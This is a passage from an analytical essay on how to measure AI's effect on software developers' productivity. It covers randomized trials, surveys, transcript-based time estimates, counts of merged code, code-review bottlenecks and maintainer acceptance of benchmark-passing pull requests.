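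METR thinks these numbers probably understate the real effect. More developers than before said they wouldn't want to do half of their work without AI, even for pay, so the trial lost the people who expected the most from AI. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had left some tasks out of the trial because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that would take 20 hours without AI but two with it.

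A trial can understate how much time AI saves if developers hold back the tasks it speeds up most. Suppose a developer has ten tasks. Eight take two hours each without AI and 10% less with it. The other two take 20 hours each without AI and only two with it. AI cuts the total from 56 hours to 18.4, or by 67%. If the developer keeps the two big tasks out of the trial, the trial will show a saving of 10%.

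But 67% could also be too high. Without AI, the developer might never have spent 20 hours on either of the big tasks. In that case, AI made two extra jobs worth doing rather than saving 36 hours, and the gain depends on the value of those jobs.

METR thinks that selection affected only a minority of developers and tasks, which limits the bias. This is less reassuring if the missing tasks were the longest ones or the missing developers were the heaviest users of AI, as METR suspects. The pay cut probably also increased refusals, so the number of refusals is a poor measure of how much more useful AI had become.

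Other problems arose after developers submitted their tasks. Some were less likely to finish tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them. When developers ran several agents at once, their reported times were unreliable. Some wrote more tests or documentation in one condition than in the other, so the times with and without AI don't always cover the same work.

*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), a blog post, examines METR's published data for larger effects among particular tasks and developers. Across the whole sample, AI cut task time by about 6%. It cut time by 12% on tasks where developers had forecast a saving of at least an hour, and by 5% on the rest. Developers may therefore have some idea of where AI will help, even if they overestimate how much. The largest estimated effect for any one developer was a 25%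 reduction in task time.

TFD then tries to adjust for the missing tasks and people. If half of each were missing, and they resembled the upper end of those in the data, the saving would be around 20%. TFD presents this only as a rough exercise and gives no intervals, and the one-hour cutoff was chosen partly because it produced larger differences. The method also can't capture a task that shrinks from 20 hours to two if developers kept all such tasks out of the trial. I would treat 20% as an illustration of how selection can affect the estimate, not as an upper limit.

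After talking to participants, METR concluded that AI was probably speeding up developers more in early 2026 than a year earlier. It called its data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the change.

### Coding agents in 2025 and 2026

Research on agents has lagged well behind their use. *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (May 2026) describes every productivity study it reviews as covering completion or conversational tools. That description fits nearly every study before METR's first trial, but not quite the trial itself, in which developers used Cursor's agent on just over half of the tasks that allowed AI.

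The larger studies of agents count finished work instead of timing tasks. According to LeadDev, Suproteem Sarkar of the University of Chicago compared 24 organizations that used Cursor's agent with eight similar ones that didn't in a 2025 study. He found that those using the agent by default merged 39% more pull requests, with no significant rise in the share of changes that developers soon had to reverse. But eight organizations is a small comparison group, and a company may well adopt an agent just when it is planning to ship more software.

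Sarkar later worked with Cursor on a study of 500 companies between July 2025 and March 2026, described in Melas-Kyriazi's *Better AI models enable more ambitious work*. The study covers much better models, but it examines how developers' use of AI changed, so it can't fill the gap left by METR's trial.

The most detailed evidence comes from Microsoft, which gave its engineers two command-line agents, Claude Code and GitHub's Copilot CLI, in early 2026. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026) followed engineers who used either tool in the week of January 5. It estimated what they would have produced without the tools from the output, over the same period, of colleagues who never used them, based on how the two groups' output had moved together in the previous 15 months. The adopters merged 24% more pull requests than estimated, with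 an interval from 14.5% to 33.7%.

Microsoft's engineers already had Copilot's completion, chat and agent features in their code editors, so the 24% is the gain from adding a command-line agent to these older tools. The gain over working without AI could be larger.

Nobody assigned these tools at random, so the main worry is that adopters differed from everyone else. Murphy-Hill and colleagues reran the analysis as if the rollout had happened in October 2025 and found a change of −1.1%, with an interval from −10.6% to +8.6%, so adopters probably weren't already pulling ahead. This check can't rule out the effects of other changes that came at the same time as adoption. For example, an engineer who starts a big coding project in January has a good reason to try a coding agent and will merge more code anyway.

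The researchers also compared each engineer's own weeks. Engineers merged 15% more pull requests in weeks when they used an agent on three days than in weeks when they didn't use one, and 50% more in weeks when they used one on five or more days. Comparing weeks for the same engineer removes fixed differences between people, but someone who uses an agent on five days has usually also coded on five days, while someone on vacation neither uses an agent nor merges anything. Murphy-Hill and colleagues call the pattern an association for similar reasons. The same caution applies to their finding that weeks with Copilot CLI showed about twice the gain of weeks with Claude Code, especially as Microsoft owns GitHub, which makes Copilot CLI.

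Earlier results had suggested that such gains might not last. According to Murphy-Hill and colleagues, *Does AI-Assisted Coding Deliver?* (2025) found that open-source projects produced more code after adopting Cursor, but that the increase was gone by the third month. At Microsoft, the gain was 29% in February and 20% in March and April, a drop that could be due to chance. The later tools used at Microsoft may have been better, which could explain the difference. The sixteen weeks of Microsoft data are enough to detect a decline as fast as the one with Cursor, but too short to detect a slow one.

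The measured effect of AI assistance depends at least as much on what researchers count as on the tool. MIT Sloan describes research in which autocomplete raised coding activity by 40%. Adding agents that work alongside the programmer brought the increase to 140%, and adding agents that work on their own brought it to 180%. The effects were smaller at later stages, where people had to review the changes and launch the product. A forecaster could cite both the 180% from this research and the 24% from Microsoft as the productivity effect of coding agents.

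No published randomized trial of task time appears to cover the tools of late 2026. The most recent data discussed here, from Microsoft, end on April 29. They suggest a much smaller gain than the speedup of about 12x that Anthropic's staff informally report, but they describe average adopters using public models, and they count a large pull request the same as a small one. For example, splitting a huge test project into five files adds very little to the count, even though one Microsoft engineer said they would never have taken on that job before.

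### Experience and familiarity with the code

The early Copilot studies suggested that AI helps beginners most. Peng and colleagues found larger savings for less experienced freelancers. At Microsoft in 2022 and 2023, recent hires raised their output by 27% to 39%, depending on the measure, while longer-serving developers gained 8% to 13%. However, Cui and colleagues couldn't rule out that this gap was due to chance.

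Later results are less clear. In Google's trial, senior engineers and those who coded for more hours a day seemed to gain more, but again the differences could be due to chance. Among Microsoft's users of command-line agents in 2026, junior engineers and senior managers both gained more than mid-level engineers. People in their first year at the company also gained a great deal, but they would have been getting faster anyway as they settled in. According to Plushcap's summary of Sarkar's study, experienced developers were more willing to accept the agent's code. That may mean they gave it better instructions, but it is weak evidence of how long their work took.

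These results are easier to reconcile if general skill and knowledge of a particular codebase have separate effects. The developers in METR's first trial had plenty of both, and AI slowed them more on the kinds of task they knew best. The same developers found it useful for things they knew less well. One, who had never worked with Git hooks (scripts that run automatically when code changes), estimated that AI had saved him three hours. Another learned from Cursor about a helper function in his own project that he hadn't known existed. But the maintainer of a very specialized part of a codebase said there was "no way agent mode can do better than me".

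The type of tool probably matters too. Autocomplete supplies syntax and routine code that beginners don't know. Using an agent requires dividing up the work, describing each part and noticing when the result is wrong, which one Microsoft engineer thought suited senior developers best. If so, skilled programmers working in code they don't know well would gain most from agents. The subgroups in all of these studies are small, so this interpretation is plausible but not established.

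AI researchers write a lot of new code for experiments, where the trials suggest larger time savings. Engineers also maintain large training systems they know very well, which are more like the projects in METR's first trial. A forecaster who applies the same speedup to both kinds of work will probably be wrong about at least one.

### A trial that would settle the point

METR has suggested several changes to its study design. It could run shorter, more intense experiments and pay more, so that fewer people refuse to take part. It could give everyone fixed tasks, which would stop developers from holding back some of their tasks but would make the work less realistic. It could also assign each developer to work either entirely with AI or entirely without it. METR expects this to deter even more of the keenest AI users, and it would make the estimate less precise because developers differ greatly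 in speed.

A combination would work better. The people who run a project, rather than the participants, should choose tasks from its real backlog and estimate the hours for each in advance. Researchers should then randomly assign each developer to work with AI in some weeks and without it in others, with a fresh set of tasks every week. Using whole weeks avoids the problem of parallel agents, because someone running five agents can't say how much time they spent on each task but does know how many hours they worked that week. The study would measure how many estimated hours of accepted work a developer finishes per hour worked.

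A trial that assigns developers to weeks with or without AI would have to count every week, including those in which a developer finished nothing. If a developer gave up on tasks during a week without AI, the result for that week would then be lower, whereas in METR's second trial such tasks were missing from the data. Reviewers who don't know which weeks involved AI should decide which work to accept, and the trial should record the reviewers' hours too. It should also include later tasks on the same code, because *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026) reports that coding agents improve productivity but harm understanding, and poor understanding would mostly slow down the next task.

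The trial wouldn't need to be very large. The confidence interval in METR's first trial extended a factor of about 1.17 either side of its estimate. With the same precision, a finding that AI doubles speed would have an interval from about 1.7 to 2.3 times. That would distinguish a doubling from the gain of around a fifth that completion tools produced, and rule out a fivefold speedup. For forecasts of AI research, having the right participants matters more than having many. Ideally they would be engineers at a leading AI company using its internal models, but a company competing to build better AI has little reason to take AI away from its engineers for half of a month.

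Such a trial also gets harder to interpret the longer people wait to run it. Programmers who have used agents every day for a year may have become slower without them, which would account for part of AI's apparent advantage. METR's early-2025 data could help detect this. METR recorded how long 16 developers expected to take on more than a hundred tasks without AI, and how long they actually took. Only one of them had more than 50 hours of experience with Cursor at the time. If the same developers now exceed their forecasts by much more than they did then when working without AI, some of the measured speedup comes from lost skill.

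## Can surveys, transcripts and code counts replace experiments?

Trials that compare work with and without AI become harder to run as AI improves, because participants lose more time when they work without it. After the refusals in its late-2025 trial, METR said it would also use questionnaires, tests of what agents can do alone, and records of how developers ordinarily use AI. AI companies already count the code their engineers merge.

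Surveys, transcripts and code counts are cheap and up to date, and they don't require anyone to work without AI. They are fairly good at showing whether AI helps more than it did six months ago, but much worse at showing how much it helps, mainly because they tend to count time "saved" on work that people would never have done by hand.

### Three kinds of uplift

Because people change what they do when AI speeds up some tasks, METR separates three quantities. Uplift on old tasks is how many times faster a person could do their pre-AI work with AI. Uplift on new tasks is how many times longer their present work would take without AI. Uplift in value is the factor by which the value of their output per hour rises once they have rearranged their time.

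Cunningham and Whitfill (2026), in *Formal Uplift*, show that under certain conditions the three always fall in the same order:

uplift on old tasks ≤ uplift in value ≤ uplift on new tasks

If a person works T hours both before and after AI arrives, and the uplift on old tasks is A, then the old work takes T/A hours with AI. In T hours, the person could therefore do A times as much of each old task. If that is worth A times as much, the uplift in value is at least A, because a person who picks the best mix of tasks will do at least as well as one who scales up the old work.

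The upper limit works the same way in reverse. If the uplift on new tasks is B, the new work would take B × T hours without AI. Before AI, the person could therefore have done 1/B of it in T hours, for 1/B of today's value. They chose other work, which must have been worth at least that much, so today's value is at most B times the old value. Economists have used this argument since the 1920s to put limits on changes in the cost of living.

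METR gives the example of an engineer who works eight hours a day writing documents and pull requests, each of which takes an hour. Before AI, the engineer does four of each. AI then halves the time a pull request takes. The engineer still spends half the day on each kind of work, and now produces four documents and eight pull requests. The old work would now take six hours instead of eight, an uplift of 33%. The new work takes eight hours but would have taken 12 without AI, an uplift of 50%. The uplift in value lies between the two. If the value of a day's work is the square root of documents times pull requests, it rises from 4 to about 5.66, or by 41%.

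The gap widens quickly as AI gets better. Suppose a pull request used to take five hours and now takes one, while a document still takes one. Under the same value formula, the engineer still splits the day evenly, and daily output goes from four documents and 0.8 of a pull request to four of each. Uplift is now 67% on old tasks, 124% in value and 200% on new tasks. Two engineers in this position could truthfully give very different reports, one that AI had tripled their speed and the other that it had increased it by two-thirds.

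The proof assumes that doing twice as much of everything is worth twice as much. If extra work brings diminishing returns, uplift in value can fall below uplift on old tasks. The proof also assumes that people know how much AI helps with each task and divide their time to get the most value. The developers in METR's early-2025 trial misjudged AI's effect, so they didn't meet that condition.

Mistaken beliefs can reverse the order. Suppose AI halves the time for a document and does nothing for pull requests, but the engineer believes the opposite and so spends seven hours of an eight-hour day on pull requests. The engineer finishes two documents and seven pull requests, which would have taken nine hours without AI. Uplift on new tasks is 12.5%, against 33% on old tasks, and by the square-root formula the value of the day's work falls by 6%. METR mentions other complications. People sometimes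 use AI now to get better at using it later, employers can't easily reward the most valuable use of time, and there is no standard way to divide work into tasks.

### Work that people do only because AI made it cheap

Some work takes so long by hand that nobody would do it without AI. METR calls such work "Cadillac tasks" when it is worth much less than the time it would once have taken. For example, an engineer might spend an hour with an agent on a tool that would have taken 40 hours by hand. If the engineer never thought the tool was worth 40 hours but thinks it is worth an hour now, its value is at least one hour of other work and less than 40. A measure of time saved gives a factor of 40 wherever the value falls in that range.

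Cunningham and Whitfill show that uplift on new tasks can overstate the gain in value by any amount because of such tasks. One of them started building personal apps with Claude Code once Claude Opus 4.5 could produce a working app from a single request. Earlier tools had also reduced the work involved, but not enough for him to bother. Apps that would have taken him months now take minutes, but he did almost no personal programming before, which suggests that the apps weren't worth much to him. Cunningham and Whitfill think this may partly explain why workers report feeling two to ten times more productive while economic growth remains modest.

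Work that people would not have done without AI can still be valuable. Anthropic reports that in April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes to the company's software, which cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer overseeing the work estimated that a person would have needed four years to do it. Nobody had been willing to spend four years on those errors, so the fixes were probably worth less than four years of work, but they could easily have been worth many times the hours the engineer put in.

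### Asking people

Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including 129 academics and PhD students, 87 software engineers, 71 researchers and 48 founders or managers. It asked one question about speed and three about value. For the value questions, METR asked how many months people would have needed without AI to deliver work as valuable as last month's, how many equally skilled people without AI their team would have to hire to replace them, and what fraction of the value of their work they would have produced without AI.

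The median answers to the value questions ranged from 1.4 to 2 times, while the median answer on speed was 3 times. METR asked one of the value questions about three dates. The median was 1.3 times for March 2025 (in retrospect), 2 times for March 2026, and 2.5 times for March 2027 (a forecast).

Respondents gave higher answers for speed than for value, as the theory predicts if people asked about speed think of their present work. METR describes an academic who spends a tenth of the week building a website that would have taken 30 times as long by hand. Even if AI does nothing for the rest of the week, the week's work would have taken 0.9 + 0.1 × 30 = 3.9 times as long without it, however little the website matters. METR had expected a larger gap between speed and value than it found, and respondents may not have fully distinguished the two.

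Part of the range from 1.4 to 2 also comes from how METR worded its questions. The answers about months and about the fraction of value should have been roughly reciprocals but weren't. Someone who would have needed two months would have produced half as much in one.

A bigger concern is that the respondents may not be representative. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, though the rate was far higher among its own staff and their contacts. METR paid about 70% of the participants an average of $200 each. People who finish a long survey about AI have probably thought about it more than most and may hold unusual views.

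METR's own staff reported the smallest gains in value of any group. METR weakly favors the explanation that its staff know how wrong such guesses have been before and have corrected their own. But they may have corrected too far, or do work that AI helps with less. METR also examined seven respondents who gave at least two value answers of 10 or more. It could find public output from two, and is confident that both overstated the gain. It judged that a third respondent did have agents doing an impressive amount of work, but that this was a gain in speed or quantity more than in value.

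There is no reliable way to correct for the error in developers' own estimates. In the early-2025 trial, their estimates implied a speed about 1.5 times what METR measured. Dividing a reported doubling of speed by 1.5 gives a speedup of 1.3 times, but the 1.5 comes from 16 people using much older tools, and the error may have grown or shrunk since. As another check, METR asked what people would give up to keep AI for a month. The median answer was 29% of salary, which is consistent with a large gain. However, METR had Claude estimate the salaries, the answers varied enormously, and most of the benefit of an employee's extra output goes to the employer.

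### Estimating time from transcripts

Coding agents record everything a person asks them to do, so researchers don't have to rely on anyone's memory. Amy Deng of METR analyzed 5,305 Claude Code transcripts that seven of its technical staff produced in January 2026. GPT-4o shortened the transcripts, and GPT-5 estimated how long the successful parts of the work would have taken an experienced engineer who knew the project and worked without AI.

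Deng then divided the judge's estimate by the time the staff had spent. To measure that time, she split each person's day into ten-minute windows and counted those in which the person had typed at least one message. She counted a window only once, even if the person was running several agents.

The resulting savings ranged from about 1.5 to 13 times. The person with the largest savings, 11.6 times, ran more than two main agents at once on average and used Claude Code for about 11 hours on each active day. The other six averaged between 1.05 and 1.52 main agents, and their savings ranged from 2.1 to 6.3 times. Running agents in parallel may explain part of the difference, and METR's trials, in which developers did one task at a time, could have missed some of this gain. But someone running six agents may also be giving some of them work that hardly matters.

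Deng checked the judge against 34 human estimates. Four staff members estimated times for 26 of their own transcripts, and one estimated eight more using only the resulting pull requests and issues. The judge's estimates were typically within a factor of two to three of the human ones, with a correlation of 0.83 on a logarithmic scale, and in most cases they were longer. The judge tended to count a session as successful when the user quit without complaining, and because it processed each transcript separately, it couldn't detect when a later session had redone or undone the work. Staff who estimated their own daily time savings also gave lower figures than the method did.

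But nobody did any of these tasks by hand, so the check compares one set of guesses with another. The measure of time spent is also rough. Half an hour spent reading an agent's code without typing adds nothing to the total, which makes the saving look larger. A single short message, however, counts as ten minutes, which makes the saving look smaller.

Deng treats the results as a soft upper bound on the real gain, mainly because they include tasks that people wouldn't otherwise have done. About three and a half of the eight pull requests one person examined were work of this kind, and they accounted for around 47% of the estimated time. In the most extreme transcript she discusses, someone sent two messages and the agent evaluated 23 knowledge-graph tools. The judge estimated that this would have taken a person 785 minutes, a 196-fold time saving. A person working by hand might well have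 looked at three or four tools and picked one.

The transcripts also leave out the rest of the day. In Deng's example, a researcher who spends four hours using Claude Code, with a fourfold time saving, and four hours in meetings has a total uplift of 2.5. This is uplift on new tasks, because it is based on how the researcher divides the day with AI. If the researcher also spent half the day coding before AI, Amdahl's law gives an uplift on old tasks of only 1.6, and uplift in value lies between the two. The saving in the transcripts is a soft upper bound on total uplift because AI might help even more with work outside them, though Deng thinks this unlikely for these staff.

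The method gives a rough upper bound, because most of its known errors push the number up. For six of the seven people, that number was below 6.4, which is reasonable evidence against a tenfold gain for typical METR staff in January 2026. It is only weak evidence about the models of late 2026.

Estimates that start from people's old work can still be too high. Tamkin and McCrory (2025) estimated that the Claude chatbot raises productivity across the economy by about 17%. As METR explains, they found that people regularly use Claude for tasks making up about 11% of work, weighted by wages, and that it cuts the time for those tasks by 80%, a fivefold speedup. With an elasticity of substitution of 1, the gain is 0.11 × ln 5, or a little over 17%. The fivefold speedup comes from requests people chose to bring to Claude, so the result may be too high even though the task list describes jobs as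 they were before AI, which would suggest a lower limit. For example, Claude may translate a paragraph five times faster than a person but speed up the rest of a translator's work by less.

### Estimating time from merged code

The research group Epoch AI adapted Deng's method to public code. It studied 41 core contributors to the repository for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, from April 2025 to June 2026. Three AI models estimated how long an experienced engineer without AI would need to reproduce each merged pull request, and Epoch used the middle estimate. It then spread those hours evenly over the days when the contributor committed code for that pull request, and added up each person's hours for each day.

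In the second quarter of 2026, 8.2% of these contributor-days contained at least 24 hours of estimated work, more than anyone could do by hand in a day. A year earlier, the share was 2.0%.

| Quarter | Contributor-days | 12 hours or more | 24 hours or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q2 2025 (from mid-April) | 101 | 14.9% | 2.0% |
| Q3 2025 | 422 | 7.1% | 0.7% |
| Q4 2025 | 578 | 7.3% | 1.0% |
| Q1 2026 | 913 | 18.0% | 5.1% |
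| Q2 2026 (to mid-June) | 844 | 25.1% | 8.2% |

The 2.0% is a weak starting point because it represents two days out of 101. The second half of 2025 is a better one, with about nine such days in a thousand. From there, the share rose roughly ninefold in six months, more steeply than the headline comparison suggests. The timing also fits the arrival of much better coding agents around the turn of the year.

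The level of the estimates is less certain than the trend. The three models ranked pull requests in nearly the same order, but on the median pull request the highest estimate was 2.5 times the lowest. The models put 25% of days in the latest quarter above 12 hours and 8% above 24, so if the real times were double the middle estimate, 25% of days would be above 24 hours. If the real times were shorter than the estimate, the share would be below 8%. Epoch reran 20 pull requests with more reasoning and more context and got similar answers. This shows that the models are consistent, but they could still be wrong. Deng's check against human estimates doesn't validate Epoch's estimates, because her judge read whole transcripts and Epoch's models mostly saw the code.

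A day's estimated work can also exceed 24 hours without any speedup from AI, because an engineer may spend several days on something and commit it all on the last. This could explain some of the long days in early 2025, but it would explain the later rise only if contributors had changed their commit habits. Epoch's totals also leave out anything that never became a merged change in this repository, such as failed experiments or advice to colleagues, so a day with few estimated hours may still have been productive.

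Epoch treats the results as an upper bound on the time saved, because without AI the contributors would have built less or built it differently.

### Anthropic's eightfold figure

The most quoted number of this kind comes from Anthropic, which reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its typical engineer merged eight times as many lines of code per day as in 2024. Elsewhere, the same article gives the baseline as 2021–2025. Output per engineer was flat from 2021 to 2024, so the choice among those years makes little difference. But output was already rising in 2025, so including that year raises the baseline, and the same multiple would then mean a larger increase.

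Output per person grew late and fast. Kwa puts it at 2.5 times the earlier level in the last quarter of 2025, 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026 and 8 times in the second. Anthropic says it doesn't reward staff for lines of code, which removes one obvious reason to inflate the count.

Anthropic also reported that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged as of May 2026. This share is even weaker evidence about speed than the line count, because an engineer could have AI write all the code and finish no sooner. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* points out that nobody knows how to convert the share into a speedup.

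The two figures together show that lines of code track human work only loosely. If total output is eight times the old level and Claude writes 80% of it, the other 20% is still 1.6 times everything engineers used to merge. They are unlikely to be typing more by hand than before. Anthropic explains that the remainder includes code that other programs generate and some of Claude's code that the company's tracking misses.

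Code written with AI may use more lines to do the same thing. In METR's early-2025 trial, ten developers completed tasks both with and without AI, and Kwa calculates that they added 1.22 to 2.57 times as many lines when they could use it (a 95% interval). Becker and colleagues adjusted for the expected size of each task and found a smaller increase that could have been due to chance. If Anthropic's code grew wordier by a factor in Kwa's range, the eightfold rise would amount to a 3.1- to 6.6-fold rise in what the code does. Kwa's central guess of 1.83, which he calls sketchy, gives a 4.4-fold rise.

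Kwa doubts that wordier code explains much of the latest growth in output. AI was already writing most of Anthropic's code when output stood at 2.5 times the old level, and the newer models don't seem much wordier than earlier ones. He cautions, though, that nobody will trim the code if engineers become so fast that they stop reading it.

**Code of little value.** Kwa's colleagues at METR now produce plenty of code they wouldn't have written by hand, such as a diagram of how all the tasks in a project depend on each other, or a complete reworking of a project's statistics for a single check. Kwa argues that such code can't be worthless. AI speeds most people up on it by less than 25 times, so if they choose to spend an hour on it rather than on writing important code by hand, it should be worth at least a twenty-fifth as much as the important code. That minimum is very low, and it holds only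 if people use their time sensibly. Kwa concedes that they may write more code simply because it has become fun.

**Who counts as a contributor.** Anthropic divides its total by the number of people who have contributed code in the past twelve months. Salespeople who start writing small scripts with Claude would pull the average down, while occasional contributors who stop would push it up. Kwa thinks neither matters much, but Nate Rush, who worked on METR's early-2025 trial, is more suspicious. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) provides some reassurance. It tracks the same employees over time and finds that output rose as they adopted new AI tools, which a change in who works there can't explain. However, the models and the company's projects were changing too.

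Kwa says the eightfold figure is also a mean, although Anthropic refers to a "typical" engineer. If nine engineers out of ten doubled their output and the tenth produced 62 times as much as before, the mean would be exactly eight. In METR's transcripts, one person's saving was nearly twice the next highest, which suggests that a few heavy users could account for much of the total.

The effects of these problems multiply. Rush suggests that if code is 1.5 times as wordy as before and about half of it has very little value, the real increase is closer to 2.5 times than to 8 times. Kwa considers this possible but thinks the true figure is higher, and he uses it to estimate the effect on research. Neither can determine the true figure without access to Anthropic's code.

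Later numbers make the count look even less useful. Amplifying, citing the company's own measures, reports that Anthropic's average daily code volume per engineer in the third quarter of 2026 was more than 45 times the 2024 average. That would be more than a fivefold rise in one quarter, after a rise of about 1.4 times the quarter before. Kwa had simply extended the earlier trend and got a little over 10 times by the end of June. Better models may account for some of the jump, and "code volume" may include code that engineers never merged. But useful work per engineer almost certainly didn't grow fivefold in three months, so a forecaster who put 45 into a formula designed for the eightfold figure would get far too high an answer.

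### How to calibrate the measures

The AI judges are the easiest to test. Researchers could give a judge the code changes that developers made without AI in METR's early-2025 trial, and compare its estimates with the recorded times. This would cost almost nothing. The developers knew their projects unusually well, so their times would be a strict standard for a judge that estimates how long an ordinary experienced engineer would take. Deng also proposes running the transcript method alongside a randomized trial, to see whether its estimated savings predict the trial's results. Transcripts are plentiful. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analyzed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions.

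Companies could correct their line counts by having the same model delete every line it can from samples of code written before and after they adopted AI, without changing what the code does. The difference in how much it removes would show how much wordier the code has become. To avoid overcounting low-value work, they could pick merged changes at random and ask managers how many hours of an engineer's time they would have approved for each one before AI. If a change would have taken 40 hours by hand but the manager would have approved only three, it should count as three hours.

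METR likewise recommends asking managers or people who study productivity, since they may judge the value of work more soberly than the person who did it. It would also like to survey the same respondents again to see whether those who forecast an uplift of 2.5 for March 2027 report one then. Its most demanding suggestion is to ask people what they would accept to give up AI for a month, and then take it away from some of them. Respondents would have a reason to answer carefully, and if researchers chose at random who lost access, they could compare that group's output with everyone else's.

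People are less likely to refuse a trial in which everyone can use some AI. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (November 30, 2026) randomly assigned participants to work with Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Each participant had eight hours of active working time to speed up a program that fine-tunes an AI model. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the level that those with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a speedup of 1.8 times. Because everyone did the same task, nobody could switch to work that AI had made quicker. But the trial used a single task with a clear numerical score, which is the kind of work agents do best.

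Researchers could run such a comparison for each new model against the one before and multiply the results, as statisticians do when they link price indices from year to year. To find the total gain over working without AI, they would also need one comparison with people using no AI, and METR's early-2025 trial offers a rough one for the models of that time. Errors would multiply too, so if each of five results were 10% too high, the final figure would be about 60% too high.

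## How much of the saved time goes into review?

Counts of merged code don't include the hours other people spend reviewing it. A change takes less work to write with AI, but AI doesn't increase the number of people who know the code well enough to approve it.

Suppose a team submits 100 changes a week and its reviewers can handle 110. If changes arrive at random and some reviews take much longer than others, a standard queueing formula gives an average time to get through review of 1/(110 − 100) of a week, or half a working day. Raising submissions to 105 doubles that to a full day. If submissions instead double to 200 while review capacity rises by a fifth, to 132, the backlog grows by 68 changes a week, and after ten weeks a new change waits more than five weeks for review. The team then merges only 32% more changes than before, despite submitting twice as many.

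Review can limit output even when it uses up little of the time saved. If a change takes four hours to write and one to review, and AI halves the writing time but adds 12 minutes to the review, the total falls from 5 hours to 3.2. The extra review uses up a tenth of the two hours saved on writing. A team whose developers could all review each other's work would merge 56% more changes in the same hours. But if only a few people can judge the code, their time limits output, because the other developers can't use the hours they save to help with review.

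No team lets a backlog grow forever. Authors submit less, reviewers skim, or the company lets some changes through without a person reading them.

### More pull requests, and a longer wait for some

vLLM and SGLang are open-source programs for running language models, so they are part of the infrastructure of AI itself. According to *Engineering Signals of Human-AI Collaboration in the Agentic Coding Era*, vLLM merged an average of 38 pull requests a month between February and September 2023, and 797 a month between January 2025 and June 2026. SGLang went from 42 a month in early 2024 to 743. The typical change stayed small, at around 20 added lines.

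Reviewers seem to have had trouble keeping up. The ratio of pull requests merged to pull requests people opened each month fell from 0.69 to 0.54 in vLLM and from 0.70 to 0.62 in SGLang. At a ratio of 0.54, a project that merges 800 changes a month leaves another 680 waiting or rejected. Half of vLLM's merged changes since January 2025 were merged in about a day, but the slowest tenth took at least 16.8 days. Comments per change roughly quadrupled in both projects, and bots account for only an estimated 15–20% of the increase.

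However, little of this growth came from programmers working faster. vLLM went from about 12 contributors a month to 274, while merged changes per person stayed at roughly three. At SGLang, changes per person rose from three to four. Both projects attracted far more contributors, which would have strained their reviewers even without AI. AI may have made it easier for newcomers to contribute, but the data have no comparison group to show this.

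The same study attributes less than 0.2% of merged changes to bots and calls the growth "overwhelmingly human-driven". But it counts a change as human if it came from a person's account, even if an agent wrote the code. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026) explains that completion tools leave no visible trace in a repository. Agents often leave traces in branch names, co-author lines and configuration files, but these are incomplete and change quickly. Any study that sorts public pull requests into human-written and AI-written ones will therefore misclassify some.

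Company records provide better evidence. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at an unnamed business-software company from January 2024 to April 2026, using logs of how much each developer used Cursor or Claude Code. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. By April 2026, the average active developer was opening 2.09 times as many pull requests as in early 2025. The researchers' main estimate is that a developer's own use of AI raised output 1.46-fold, though some of their other methods give lower estimates. They can't tell how much of the remaining growth also came from AI.

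The company's number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold while its number of reviewers grew 1.5-fold, so each reviewer handled about twice as many. The median change also grew, from 35 lines to 61. When He and colleagues compared changes by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size, AI-written ones took about 20% longer from first human review to merge. They received about 9% more comments but no more rounds of revision, and the company merged them as often as other changes.

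The 20% figure measures calendar time. A change can sit open all day while a reviewer spends ten minutes on it, so the figure is a poor guide to how many hours of work review took. The AI-written changes may also have been harder than other changes of the same size.

Results from public projects are harder to reconcile. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) reports that maintainers merged agents' pull requests slightly faster than people's, though the difference was negligible by its statistical measure, and that four of the five agents drew more comments than people did. Changes by OpenAI's Codex were merged fastest and with the least discussion, while those by Cognition's Devin drew much more. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) instead reports that agents' changes were merged several times faster than people's,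 with less discussion.

Some of these findings depend on definitions. In the data that Agarwal and colleagues analyzed, 40.1% of agents' pull requests were examined only by the developer who had set the agent to work. The equivalent share for human pull requests was 21.5%. Agents' changes get more independent review than human ones if that developer counts as a reviewer, but less if the developer counts as the author.

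### Would a maintainer merge the code?

Maintainers may reject code that passes every test. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) measures how often this happens. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real issues from open-source projects, and AI solutions to them are graded by automated tests. METR had four maintainers from three of the projects review 296 AI-written changes without telling them whether a person or an AI had written each one. The models dated from mid-2024 to September 2025.

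The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written changes that passed the tests. That figure allows for inconsistency among maintainers, who accepted only 68% of 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged. METR divided the AI's acceptance rate by 68%, so a raw rate of 34% counts as 50%. Even after this correction, the models scored about 24 percentage points lower with maintainers than with the automatic grader. Many rejections were about style or project conventions, but in some cases the code didn't fix the problem or broke something else.

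The agents had a single attempt and no feedback, which put them at a disadvantage because human contributors normally get comments and try again. But METR also told the maintainers to ignore missing tests, which favored the agents. The tasks were small, with human solutions changing about 17 lines on average, against more than 500 in an earlier METR comparison that covered 18 tasks and one model.

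SWE-bench Verified has since become much less useful. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* called it "increasingly contaminated", meaning models had seen some of the material in training. The tests used for grading can also be too strict. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* points out that developers write tests to check one particular change, so they may reject a different solution that works. METR looked for this problem and found it in only one of 27 issues.

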